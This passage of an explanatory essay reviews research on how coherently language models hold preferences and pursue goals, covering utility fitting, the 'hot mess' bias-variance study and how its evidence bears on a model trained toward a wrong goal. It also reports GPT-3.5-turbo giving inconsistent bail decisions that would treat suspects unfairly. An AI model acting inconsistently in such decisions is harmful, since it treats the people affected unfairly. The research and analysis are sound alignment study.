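The ten-to-one exchange rate may also exaggerate the preference. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of *N* lives in each country as *a* ln(*N*) + *b*. If *a* is the same for both countries, a ten-to-one rate means that the utility gap between the countries equals *a* ln(10), which is also the gap between one life and ten lives in the same country. If a model's utility is barely higher for ten lives than for one, a tiny preference between countries could produce this rate.

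The two papers are compatible, because a model can rank outcomes consistently when every question has the same format and still give different answers when the format changes. Newer results suggest that changes in wording, at least, have become less of a problem. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that eight of nine models always gave the same answer to reworded value questions, while people did so about 85% of the time. But the ninth model, Scout, contradicted itself on about 21% of pairs of opposing personality statements, even though it gave the same answer about 93% of the time when a question was repeated.

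### The "hot mess" hypothesis

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in a 2023 essay that more intelligent entities behave less coherently, meaning that a single goal describes their behaviour less well. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. In his survey, one group ranked AI models, humans, other living things and organisations by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are only impressions, and people may find a simple creature coherent because it does so few things.

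Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), who include Sohl-Dickstein, tested the idea on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over the runs, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong option. Variance is how much the answers differ between runs. Incoherence here means the share of the error that comes from variance.

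This share doesn't measure how often a model contradicts itself. On a question with two options, scored by squared error, variance makes up 90% of the error for a model that is right in 90% of runs and 10% for a model that is right in 10% of runs. Yet in both cases, two runs disagree 18% of the time. A model can therefore become more "incoherent" by this measure simply because it has stopped making the same mistake every time.

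Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini (all 2025) and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The variance share was higher on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Such tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared runs of the same task. Longer runs had a higher variance share, although they were about as accurate as shorter ones.

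That does not show that long reasoning causes incoherence, because a model may reason longer in runs where it already has difficulty deciding. When Hägele and colleagues allowed more reasoning, the variance share fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

The results for model size only partly support the hypothesis. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The share of error due to variance fell with size on easy questions, but it stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that steps towards a function's minimum. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

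Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But nearly all of their tasks had a clear right answer, and they believe training had not given the models a meaningfully wrong objective for these tasks. They acknowledge that where the objective is badly specified, the resulting error could dominate as models improve. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a model would behave if training had given it the wrong goal.

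Hägele and colleagues' findings also don't contradict *Utility Engineering*, which averaged over repeated answers and so removed much of the variance that Hägele and colleagues measured. In one test, averaging the answers from several runs reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of runs and left the bias unchanged. A model could have a stable ranking on average and still act erratically on any one occasion.

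### Separate prompts and a single task

A model can contradict itself between two conversations and still pursue one task coherently. Suppose it is planning a building project and estimates a 70% chance that a supplier will deliver on time. In another conversation it might have said 50%. But once it has written 70% into its plan, the figure is in context for every later step, and the model can use it to order materials and schedule work. The parts of the plan will be consistent with each other, though the estimate may be bad. Similarly, GPT-5's election forecasts were almost perfectly coherent when it could see its recent answers.

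The contradiction becomes a problem when parts of the task don't share a context. For example, one copy of the model might schedule the builders assuming the supplier will be on time, while another rents storage assuming the supplier will be late. The same could happen to a single model on a long job if the original estimate drops out of its context and it has to make a new one.

Actions that the model cannot undo make this worse. Hägele and colleagues point out that variance usually builds up over a series of steps unless something corrects it. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, with independent errors and no chance to fix them, will fail more than half of all 35-step tasks. Averaging over many runs does not help if the first run has already done something irreversible, such as spending money.

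Some tasks also require consistency between cases. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions on 1,560 suspects, then asked again with the suspects' criminal records changed. In 78 cases, the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to an otherwise identical one with a worse record. Each decision might look reasonable alone, but a court that relied on the model would treat people unfairly.
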